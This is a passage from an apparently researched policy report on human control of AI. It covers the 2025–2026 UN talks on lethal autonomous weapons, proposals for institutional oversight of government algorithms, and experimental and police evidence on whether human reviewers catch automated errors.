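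The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if they are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. This would exclude, in the ICRC's example, a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard but not once they get off, and a weapon programmed in the morning to attack it could hit it in the afternoon, after they have left. A tank's status is much less likely to change.

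States that support a treaty give somewhat different reasons. Panama argued in the September talks that human control is necessary to establish who is legally responsible for a violation. Bangladesh wanted to stop human involvement from becoming "merely remote or procedural". The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* explains that EU states generally favour the two-tier model and want people to remain accountable and able to control their weapons and decide on lethal force. Austria fears that without common rules, many national interpretations will undermine the law.

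States banned blinding laser weapons in a protocol before those weapons were in wide use, and the ICRC thinks they can act just as early on autonomous weapons. The precedent is encouraging, but few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas several armed forces expect autonomy to give them a large advantage. The ICRC itself also describes autonomous weapons as spreading fast.

### How the Geneva text changed

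The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

In the draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the central sentence required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects complied with international law. States were to ensure it through measures that included the following:

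- A responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations with due regard for ethics.
- Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, so that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects.
- A bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission limits without human intervention.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself, or both.
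- A defined perimeter, with use restricted to military objects.

These measures would make "control" much more concrete than the phrase alone does. A commander could meet most of them without watching the weapon. The draft therefore allowed people to be over the loop, as long as they set limits tight enough that they could foresee what the weapon would do.

States disagreed over the term "human control". In March 2026 the United States rejected it and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute. By the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, delegates were discussing "control and human judgement". Israel and Singapore welcomed the change. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to put "human" before both "control" and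 "judgement". Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that make a force comply with the law.

The word order matters in cases like a drone's geofence, software that keeps the drone inside a set area. The new wording makes it easier for a state to count the geofence itself as control, while under the old wording the state would have to identify the person who drew the boundary and explain what they knew about the area. Both wordings can lead to the same result when someone has drawn the boundary carefully, but the old one puts more pressure on states to show that someone did.

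With a day and a half left, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. He had removed a paragraph restricting the manufacture and transfer of weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, he had to choose between "shall", which some delegations rejected as treaty language, and "should", which risked weakening duties that states already have. Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against weakening it further.

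Further dilution followed. In Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the organisation blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening widely supported provisions. The main changes, as the chair and Human Rights Watch describe them, were these:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Elements agreed on 4 September 2026 |
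|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Legal standard | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict (the chair); IHL only (Human Rights Watch) |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Life cycle | Safeguards apply to design, development and use | No reference to design and development |
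| Manufacture and transfer | Restrictions on systems that can't comply with IHL | Paragraph removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required in the July 2026 draft | No reference; people must be able to understand the use and anticipated effects |

The loss in the last row is probably the most serious for human oversight. The ICRC had called predictability and reliability essential to making control meaningful. A commander who limits a drone to attacking tanks has controlled its effects only if it reliably tells tanks from tractors. A duty to make the effects understandable may cover some of the same ground, since nobody can understand the effects of a weapon that behaves erratically. But it gives a lawyer less to argue from than a duty to make the weapon reliable.

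Even so, the elements have some substance. When he presented them to diplomats the following week, in den Bosch said they require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and specify how people exercise them. His summary appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is also a machine transcript. The group had also agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, on prohibitions that follow from IHL, and on measures concerning responsibility. Russia and the United States both accepted the report, as the consensus rule required.

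### What Türkiye, Russia and Austria read into it

Hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated its interpretation of the text for the record, according to the United Nations transcript. It said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye takes "must" in the text to reflect only the obligations that each state already has. This matters because Türkiye isn't party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. Türkiye also said that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

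At the preparatory meeting the next week, Russia described human control as important for compliance with IHL, but wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" to states. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm done in war. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It still considered the text a solid basis, and wanted the review conference in November to turn it into a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

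All three had joined the same consensus. If Türkiye is right about the elements, they contain only what a state's lawyers should already have told it. Austria's approach depends on states later agreeing to more than that. Türkiye's recorded interpretation doesn't bind the others, but it would help Türkiye argue in future talks that it had never accepted control and human judgement as a new duty.

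The ICRC takes a middle position. It told the group that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself, but that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC sees this requirement as following from existing law. It agrees with Türkiye that constant direct control isn't required. It considers all of the measures mandatory, although their details vary. Canada, however, told the same meeting that it doesn't regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

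### A mandate to elaborate

Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument, but the proposal failed. The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", as the conference's president explained in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

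The group of experts will develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

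The number of states counted as supporting the treaty depends on the question asked. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 make up about 55 per cent of the parties, which would be enough to win a vote, but under consensus a single objection can block the decision. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

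The General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. In December 2024 it also adopted one on military AI more broadly, which affirmed that international law applies throughout a system's life cycle. These resolutions show where most governments stand, but they are recommendations, so an armed force can ignore them without breaching a legal duty.

Treaty supporters could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No single government could then block the text. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. Russia calls any discussion outside the CCW counterproductive. Supporters must therefore choose between a weaker treaty that the main military powers might join and a stronger one that might bind mostly states without advanced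 autonomous weapons. The stronger treaty could still influence states outside it by making such weapons harder to sell or to use alongside allies, but this would take years.

### A missile-defence system with seconds to fire

Suppose a missile flies towards a base at one kilometre per second and the radar detects it 15 kilometres away. The base has 15 seconds before impact. If the radar takes four seconds to identify the object and the interceptor needs six to reach a safe distance, the crew has five seconds to understand the alert, decide and act. If twelve missiles arrive together, the crew has the same five seconds for all of them.

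Singapore used a similar example in September to oppose a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate argued that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in so short a time. If a treaty required a person to approve each interception, commanders would have to break it or accept that some missiles would get through.

The battery example is a good argument against constant human control, but a poor one against the ICRC's proposed binding rule, which doesn't require such control. Under that rule, the battery could fire at a missile automatically because a missile is a military objective by nature. The crew would limit the battery's area and hours of operation and keep a way to switch it off. Directive 3000.09 reaches nearly the same result and exempts a supervised battery protecting a crewed base from the two senior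 reviews.

The more important decisions come before the attack. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its two crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the person with authority over the launch had about a minute to decide. The British board of inquiry found that the causes included overly broad criteria for classifying missiles. It also criticised training that hadn't focused on identifying false alarms.

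Narrower classification criteria would have helped more than another person at the console. A commander can also hold automatic fire unless radar shows an actual attack, keep friendly aircraft out of the sector and practise with false alarms. Under the American approach, a commander might judge these steps appropriate. A treaty with the December draft's measures would oblige states to limit the system and train the crew, but it wouldn't specify how broad the criteria should be. Under either approach, the person who sets up the battery exercises most of the control before anyone sees a missile.

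### A drone that searches an area for hours

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search 100 square kilometres for six hours and destroy any tank it finds. At launch, reconnaissance shows no civilians nearby. In the fifth hour, a family takes shelter in a barn beside a tank. The drone correctly identifies the tank and attacks it.

There was time for human judgement here, so the decision must have been automated for another reason. The commander may have too few operators, or may expect the enemy to jam the radio link. If the link works, the drone can send a picture and wait for a person to decide, which puts that person in the loop. The Lieber Institute commentary describes such a case, in which an operator on a destroyer launches a loitering munition towards a suspected hostile vessel and must use judgement before authorising the attack.

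Without a link, the American directive still offers some protection. The senior reviews apply because the drone selects targets itself and doesn't defend a base. Its search must stay within the time and area that the commander intended, though the commander can intend a search of six hours. IHL requires a proportionality judgement, and the commander made one at launch on information that was accurate at the time. Whether that judgement is enough depends partly on whether "the attack" means the whole mission or the strike on the tank. Under the first position, which relies on commanders' judgement, each state's lawyers decide which meaning applies.

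Under the ICRC's two additions, the drone couldn't search for people with rifles or for a farm truck that had carried ammunition that morning. But neither addition would protect the family, because a tank is a military objective by nature. Only the requirement that users anticipate and limit the weapon's effects in the circumstances of the attack could protect them. A short search of empty desert would easily meet that requirement, but a six-hour search among farms might well not. The ICRC accepts that the measures set no maximum area or duration, so two states could apply the same treaty in good faith and reach different conclusions.

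A timer that disables the drone after six hours would satisfy the December draft's wording on deactivation, which accepts self-deactivation as an alternative to human intervention. But nobody could use the timer to call off the strike on the barn. For long searches, the experts could require the drone to stop attacking when it loses its link, or require a person to reassess the area at fixed intervals and check again for civilians before letting the drone continue. Armed forces that want drones that resist jamming would presumably object because commanders would lose some of that advantage.

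The definition of an autonomous weapon could matter as much as the limits on its use. Before the group adopted the September text, in den Bosch stated his understanding of it, according to the United Nations transcript that also contains Türkiye's statement. A drone sent after "any tank" chooses among a category of targets, so it counts as an autonomous weapon. A drone sent only after a particular formation of tanks that the commander's own staff have identified would seem to fall outside the definition, because that formation is a "specific group of targets". Yet the drone might take five hours to find those tanks, and by then they could be parked beside the same barn.

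## Control by institutions rather than individual reviewers

In civilian AI, as with the missile battery, supporters of institutional control look first at decisions made long before an alert. By the time a watchlist match reaches the border officer, other people have bought the camera, set the threshold for a match and decided how many officers will work the shift. The officer can reject a bad match but can't change those decisions. Supporters therefore want the agency to show that the system is fit for use before anyone relies on it, and someone outside the agency to check.

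### Green's survey of oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) compared the roles that 41 documents from around the world set out for people. The documents included laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and vendors' manuals. Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment a system produces a particular output. He would class a monthly review of a camera's performance as institutional oversight.

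Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and ten of those concern American risk scores for criminal defendants or for child neglect. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human input, though none defines it precisely. From this survey and from research on how people use algorithms, Green argues:

1. People can't reliably perform the oversight that these policies ask of them.
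2. Requiring it anyway reassures the public about flawed systems and moves the blame for harm from leaders and vendors to front-line staff.
3. An agency should therefore have to justify a system, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

Green found the documents through news stories, academic literature and searches for recent legislation, so his counts apply only to the documents he collected, not to policies worldwide. He also read the EU's AI Act in its 2021 proposed form.

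### Whether reviewers can do what policies ask

According to Green, policies that call for meaningful input are meant to let reviewers override the system, understand it and weigh its output against everything else they know. He cites research that casts doubt on all three. People often override algorithms when they shouldn't, as they did in his experiments with Yiling Chen. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

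He also sees a problem with asking staff to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and staff can find it harder to judge its predictions than to make their own.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who is less accurate overall can still help by having information that the system lacks. A border officer can look at a passport, for example, although a judge has no way to look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Officers who can check don't always do so. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

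However, Green also notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their risk tool's errors. He calls how much review can be improved an open empirical question, and finds it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. The evidence therefore supports the claim that an agency can't assume its own staff can catch an algorithm's errors, but not that people are unable to. The EDPS likewise calls many common assumptions about human monitoring overly optimistic, but suggests ways to improve it.

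### Whether a promise of review protects weak systems

Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the court let judges use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because if the score never changes a sentence, there's no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's worries about error and due process remain.

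When a score tips a close case, the outcome depends on the quality of the score, which is what the court was worried about. This weakens the possible defense that a score may properly tip close cases even though it made no difference to Loomis.

Other officials have praised an algorithm while shifting responsibility for it to human reviewers. Austria's employment service promoted its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, then told critics it was only a "second opinion". After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man based on a face match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

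Officials in these cases used human review as a defence, but Green has no comparison to show that the agencies would have dropped the systems without it. The Department of Homeland Security's earlier practice is closer to direct evidence. The department cited human review to keep tools out of a stricter category, so the reviewer replaced other safeguards. The danger Green describes is therefore greatest under rules that drop other duties once a person is involved. Canada's directive and the current American memorandum keep those duties in place.

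Green adds that good review wouldn't answer every objection. He wants a ban on police facial recognition, partly because he believes it would violate civil liberties even if it were accurate. Such objections are one reason he wants elected representatives involved.

### What an agency would have to show

Under Green's proposal, the agency first writes a public report. It must show that no "red line" rules out the use, and then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for decisions with such stakes. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can examine its code and training data. Together, these answers suggest who should decide:

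| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with help from the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with help from the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

A permit renewal with fixed criteria could go in the bottom left, and an asylum decision supported by an untested credibility score in the top right. The asylum office couldn't make up for the lack of testing by adding a reviewer.

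An agency that wants people to work with an algorithm must test the two together. Green suggests cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public to find problems, followed by experiments with practitioners. For the watchlist camera, officers might judge a set of travellers with and without the software's alerts. The agency would go ahead only if the alerts improved the officers' decisions and the officers could catch incorrect alerts. It would also need a plan to monitor overrides after launch for problems such as racial disparities.

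The report then goes to the public or an elected body for approval. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval since 2018 before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how it took them into account. Notice and comment is a weaker check than a council vote because the agency still makes the decision.

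The proposal doesn't depend on the broadest version of Green's claim about reviewers. If officers catch errors with some systems and miss them with others, an agency has even more reason to test its own systems. Laboratory results may overstate how well officers catch errors, though, since people in an experiment expect mistakes, while an officer on duty might see one false match a week.

### Designed, in place and working

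Auditors distinguish between a control that is well designed, one that is in place and one that works. A fire door can be correct on the architect's drawing and missing from the building, or it can be there with a chair holding it open. The same distinction applies to the main institutional controls on a watchlist camera:

| Control | Designed | In place | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before deployment | A rule names who can refuse the camera and what evidence they need | A dated approval precedes the first use | Approvers have rejected or changed weak proposals |
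| Independent testing | The test plan covers low sun, old photographs and the agency's own officers | The tester has reported to someone who can act | Error rates at the border match those in the test |
| Power to suspend | A set number of false stops triggers a shutdown | Someone on every shift can order it | Staff switched the camera off in time during a drill or a real fault |
| Public register | Entries give the purpose, the owner and the error rates | The camera has a current entry | A traveller's lawyer can find the entry and use it |
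| External audit | Auditors may see logs and interview staff | An audit has taken place | The agency fixed the faults and the auditors checked |

Documents can usually show that a control has been designed and put in place. To show that it works, the agency needs data on outcomes, which cost more to collect and may embarrass the agency. The late impact assessment for Mobile Fortify shows that staff may start using a system before a control is fully in place.

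Approval has the most force before an agency has trained its staff and begun to depend on the system. It also lets an outside body ask whether police should use a tool at all. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in law enforcement, told a parliamentary inquiry that independent oversight is a prerequisite for AI systems. Its example was the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition, which Britain's equality regulator considers incompatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. That view didn't prevail in the High Court, but an officer checking one match at a time could hardly have raised the question.

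### What public auditors found

In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) advises audit and risk committees in public bodies. It lists human oversight of automated decisions as a guardrail, alongside bias testing, data protection controls, acceptable-use policies and clear accountability. The guide warns about pilots that drift into live use without proper controls. It suggests that committees ask how management will use evidence to stop, scale or redesign a pilot, and whether senior leaders ensure that legal and ethical duties "are being met in practice".

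Several of these questions are about whether controls work, but none is about how often reviewers catch errors. The closest is whether the organisation is identifying and mitigating overreliance on automation, which a manager could answer by pointing to a training course. A committee could easily ask for figures as well.

These committees also belong to the bodies they scrutinise. The National Audit Office is independent of government, and in *The NAO’s AI Strategy* it promises independent assurance over how public bodies use AI. It can report a faulty system to Parliament but can't order a department to switch it off.

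Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve national audit institutions used more than 92 shared questions to compare their governments' readiness for AI. Israel's state comptroller coordinated the work for EUROSAI, the European association of such institutions. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) reports that every country had a dedicated body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published AI guidelines, so officials in the rest had to oversee AI without a published standard.

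The auditors also found that ethics often remained a matter of principle "without consistent, testable assurance". Many governments reported higher productivity but didn't consistently monitor or evaluate their projects, and their targets often emphasized efficiency over risk and service quality. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts. The auditors recommended defined accountability, traceability and, where appropriate, checks before deployment.

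These findings only partly support Green's case. They show that governments are adopting AI faster than they can prove its value, but also that the institutions he would rely on are short of expertise. The audit measured national preparedness, not how well particular reviewers or approval bodies perform, and some participants could not answer every question.

### Proposals for British law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached a conclusion similar to Green's in September 2026. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, on the principle that responsibility for preventing harm should lie with those best able to prevent it. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that systems with a high risk of human rights harms should need prior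 approval. British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks.

According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee doesn't accept the mere presence of a human in the loop as meaningful involvement, because the person may lack the information or independence to scrutinise the output properly. Information and independence are close to two of the conditions in Sterz and colleagues' test, knowledge and freedom to act.

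Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, focuses more on what happens after approval. He proposes assessing each system's effects on human rights before deployment, limiting approval to specified uses and setting an expiry date, known as a sunset clause, for high-risk systems. An authority independent of government and industry would then oversee periodic audits and mandatory incident reports. An agency with a camera approved for finding violent suspects would need fresh approval to use it to look for people who had overstayed their visas. This would be a useful check on the government's plan to extend live facial recognition to immigration enforcement.

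Britain's Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, opposes a single AI regulator and wants existing regulators to apply a set of principles, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records. At least 13 regulators already have remits that touch on AI. MPs have been told that a lack of resources is the greatest hurdle to regulating AI, and regulators warn that statutory powers alone won't be enough, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Parliament could create an approval body quickly, but the body would have to compete for the experts that every government in the European audit lacked.

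Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the government's deadline to respond to the committee passed without any commitments.

### What institutional control can't do

Institutional checks are slow. A council that meets once a month can't approve a software update on the day it arrives, and much AI now reaches agencies through updates. The National Audit Office points out that suppliers routinely build AI into ordinary software, where users may not notice it. An approval rule that applies only to new purchases would miss a records system that began summarising files after an update. Agencies could require suppliers to announce such changes and keep new functions off until someone has assessed them, but a full public hearing for each change would be excessive.

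Institutional checks also can't correct a single wrong decision as it happens. Suppose a camera scans 20,000 travellers a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. An approval body might reasonably accept that rate, and an annual audit might confirm it. Two innocent people would still be stopped every day, and each would need an officer who could check their passport and let them go.

The officer can't see the pattern. At two false matches a day, the agency would have about 730 in a year. If 500 of them involved women, an analyst would notice, but an officer who had handled a dozen probably wouldn't. The analyst could then have the threshold changed or the camera withdrawn, which would help future travellers but not those already stopped.

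Institutional oversight can also become a formality. A department can copy an old impact assessment, and an approval body that never refuses anything is no more of a check than an officer who confirms every match. Intelligence agencies, which have standing oversight bodies, face a similar problem. A careless institution can do more damage than a careless officer because one approval affects everyone who passes the camera. But if an approval body publishes its decisions, outsiders can at least compare them with what happened afterwards.

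There are also reasons to keep a person involved besides catching errors. *Better together* (2025), an article on fairness in the AI Act, describes human involvement as a normative and political choice. A society might choose to involve people for the sake of fairness even if machines could oversee other machines in every circumstance. For example, a traveller may reasonably want to explain himself to a person, even if the camera is usually right.

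Green would also keep the officer. He differs from most current policy on what an agency should do when nobody knows whether its officers catch the system's errors. Neither the EU's articles on oversight nor the American requirement of "suitable" oversight requires the agency to find out before it switches the camera on, so it could look for evidence later. Green would keep the camera off until the agency had run the trials, and would have to accept that a wanted man might walk through in the meantime.

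## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

The trials Green wants would show whether an agency's own officers can catch a false match. Without such trials, the statutory duties, the graded rules for departments, the officer's final decision and the commander's judgement all rest on the assumption that people can catch the machine's errors. The evidence so far is mixed, and comes mostly from experiments on other tasks and from police records.

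The override rate, meaning the share of alerts that reviewers reject, doesn't show whether they catch the machine's errors. Suppose a camera raises 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are false. One officer rejects 50 alerts, all of them false. Another rejects 50 at random, of which about 45 are correct matches. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent, but the first caught half the errors, while the second caught only about a twentieth and let about 45 wanted people go. Telling the two officers apart requires knowing which alerts were false.

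Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from a more demanding aim they call synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. An officer who rejected every alert would catch every false match, but the agency would gain nothing from using the system.

### Laypeople with a risk score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) measured the accuracy and bias of people working with a risk score. They recruited 554 online workers in the United States and showed each one profiles of 25 real defendants whom courts had released before trial. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date, and they earned more for accurate estimates. One group saw only the profiles, while the other also saw predictions from a model that Green and Chen had built to resemble the tools courts use.

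The researchers knew what each defendant had gone on to do, so they could count the false positives, which were defendants rated as likely to break the terms of their release who in fact kept to them. The false positive rate was 17.7 per cent for people without the score, 14.8 per cent for people with it and 10.1 per cent for the model alone. The score helped, but fewer than a quarter of the participants who saw it outperformed the model, so most would have done better by copying the score.

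The more confident participants were in their predictions, the less accurate they tended to be, and their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on their 25 cases. An officer's confidence in a match may therefore be weak evidence that the match is correct.

To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen compared average estimates for the same defendant:

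influence = (estimate with the score − estimate without it) ÷ (model's score − estimate without it)

The score's influence is measured on a scale from zero, if people ignored it, to one, if they adopted it. The average was 0.61. When the model rated a defendant as riskier than people had on their own, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. At those rates, if people's own estimate was 30 per cent and the model's score was 40 per cent, their estimate would rise to 36.8 per cent for a Black defendant and 35.4 per cent for a white one. That difference is small in a single case, and the evidence that the average increase differed by race is weaker than the evidence that influence did.

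Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score more often for Black defendants (30 per cent of predictions) than for white defendants (22 per cent). This seems to be partly because they added risk for previous arrests and convictions, which the score already reflected and which were more common among the Black defendants in the data.

These participants weren't judges, and half of them finished the task in 12 minutes or less. The profiles they saw added only race and gender to the model's five inputs. The results may not apply to an officer who can inspect a passport and ask questions.

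### Advice that fits what people already think

Reviewers can also follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this in the Netherlands with predictions of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. In one experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

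This selective pattern based on stereotypes appeared among members of the public, but not when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They ran the repeat shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also have guessed what the survey was about and answered more carefully than they would at work.

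Police officers may filter advice through their professional judgement instead. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own intuition, and explanations had no effect on trust. Such officers would probably stop a recommendation that seemed absurd, but they would be less likely to catch a false face match, which will often look right.

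The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied how about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany oversaw AI recommendations in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory system and others from one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own biases still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

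It is hard to blame the reviewers for missing the discrimination, because this kind of bias is visible only across many decisions. But the interviews also suggest that some of them wouldn't have acted on it even if they had noticed it. This is a failure of what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, and a better screen would not fix it.

### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether military aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft from the shape of the wings and tail, with either ten or seven seconds for each. A human analyst or an AI system then recommended an answer, and the participant could change their own. Some rounds included no advice, for comparison. The researchers randomly varied whether the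 advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. The estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge.

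The short AI courses that many agencies offer could backfire if a little knowledge makes officers more trusting of AI. But participants were not randomly assigned to learn about AI, so those with a moderate background may differ in other ways. The curve also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. And participants had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, and guessing would give 2.5.

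In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The analysis of errors used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. After adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI, AI background, age and sex, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets changed 8.3 per cent of their answers to match it and civilians changed 18.2 per cent.

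The cadets, who will go on to command soldiers, had the best result of any human reviewers in these experiments, but this doesn't show that training made the difference. The civilians had answered three years earlier, in 2022, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. AI background and practice scores didn't predict errors in the researchers' model, so the cadets' advantage must come from something else, which the experiment can't identify. Cadets changed their answers less often in general, which protects against bad advice but can also mean ignoring good advice.

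Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates the groups' distrust of the AI. The number of trials is roughly what we would expect if every easier round with AI advice were counted, so the figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested. The "tested" source was wrong as often as the other one, because correctness was random, but the researchers see the cadets' response as well-judged trust. A real test record should indicate how reliable a source is, but the cadets had only a sentence saying the source had been tested, much as an officer has only the supplier's claim unless the agency shares the results.

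In both aircraft experiments, participants saw the advice whether they wanted it or not, and neither experiment tested whether they would notice when the system failed to raise an alarm. Reviewers can also do harm by disbelieving a system that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

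### What police records show

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the system calculates a risk level, and the level determines how much protection the police provide. Officers may raise the level if they think it is too low. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's result in about 95 per cent of cases.

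Critics read officers' 95 per cent rate of agreement with the system as rubber-stamping, and they may be right. But if the system were right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it equally often. Comparing the scores with later attacks would help, but it can also mislead. If an officer correctly raises a woman's risk level and the extra police protection prevents an attack, the override looks unnecessary.

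Judges in Kentucky had a similar power to disagree with their tool and used it often, whereas reviewers in Spain rarely did. Green and Chen report that Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every pretrial release decision from 2011. The tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90 per cent of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, and then began to fall back. The rate of disagreement in either place doesn't show how many errors the reviewers caught.

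London's early trials of live facial recognition provide better evidence, because officers stopped people and found out who they were. Fussey and Murray (2019), who observed the trials for an independent report, recorded 42 alerts. Officers judged 26 of them credible and stopped 22 people. The system had wrongly matched 14 of those 22 to people on the watchlist.

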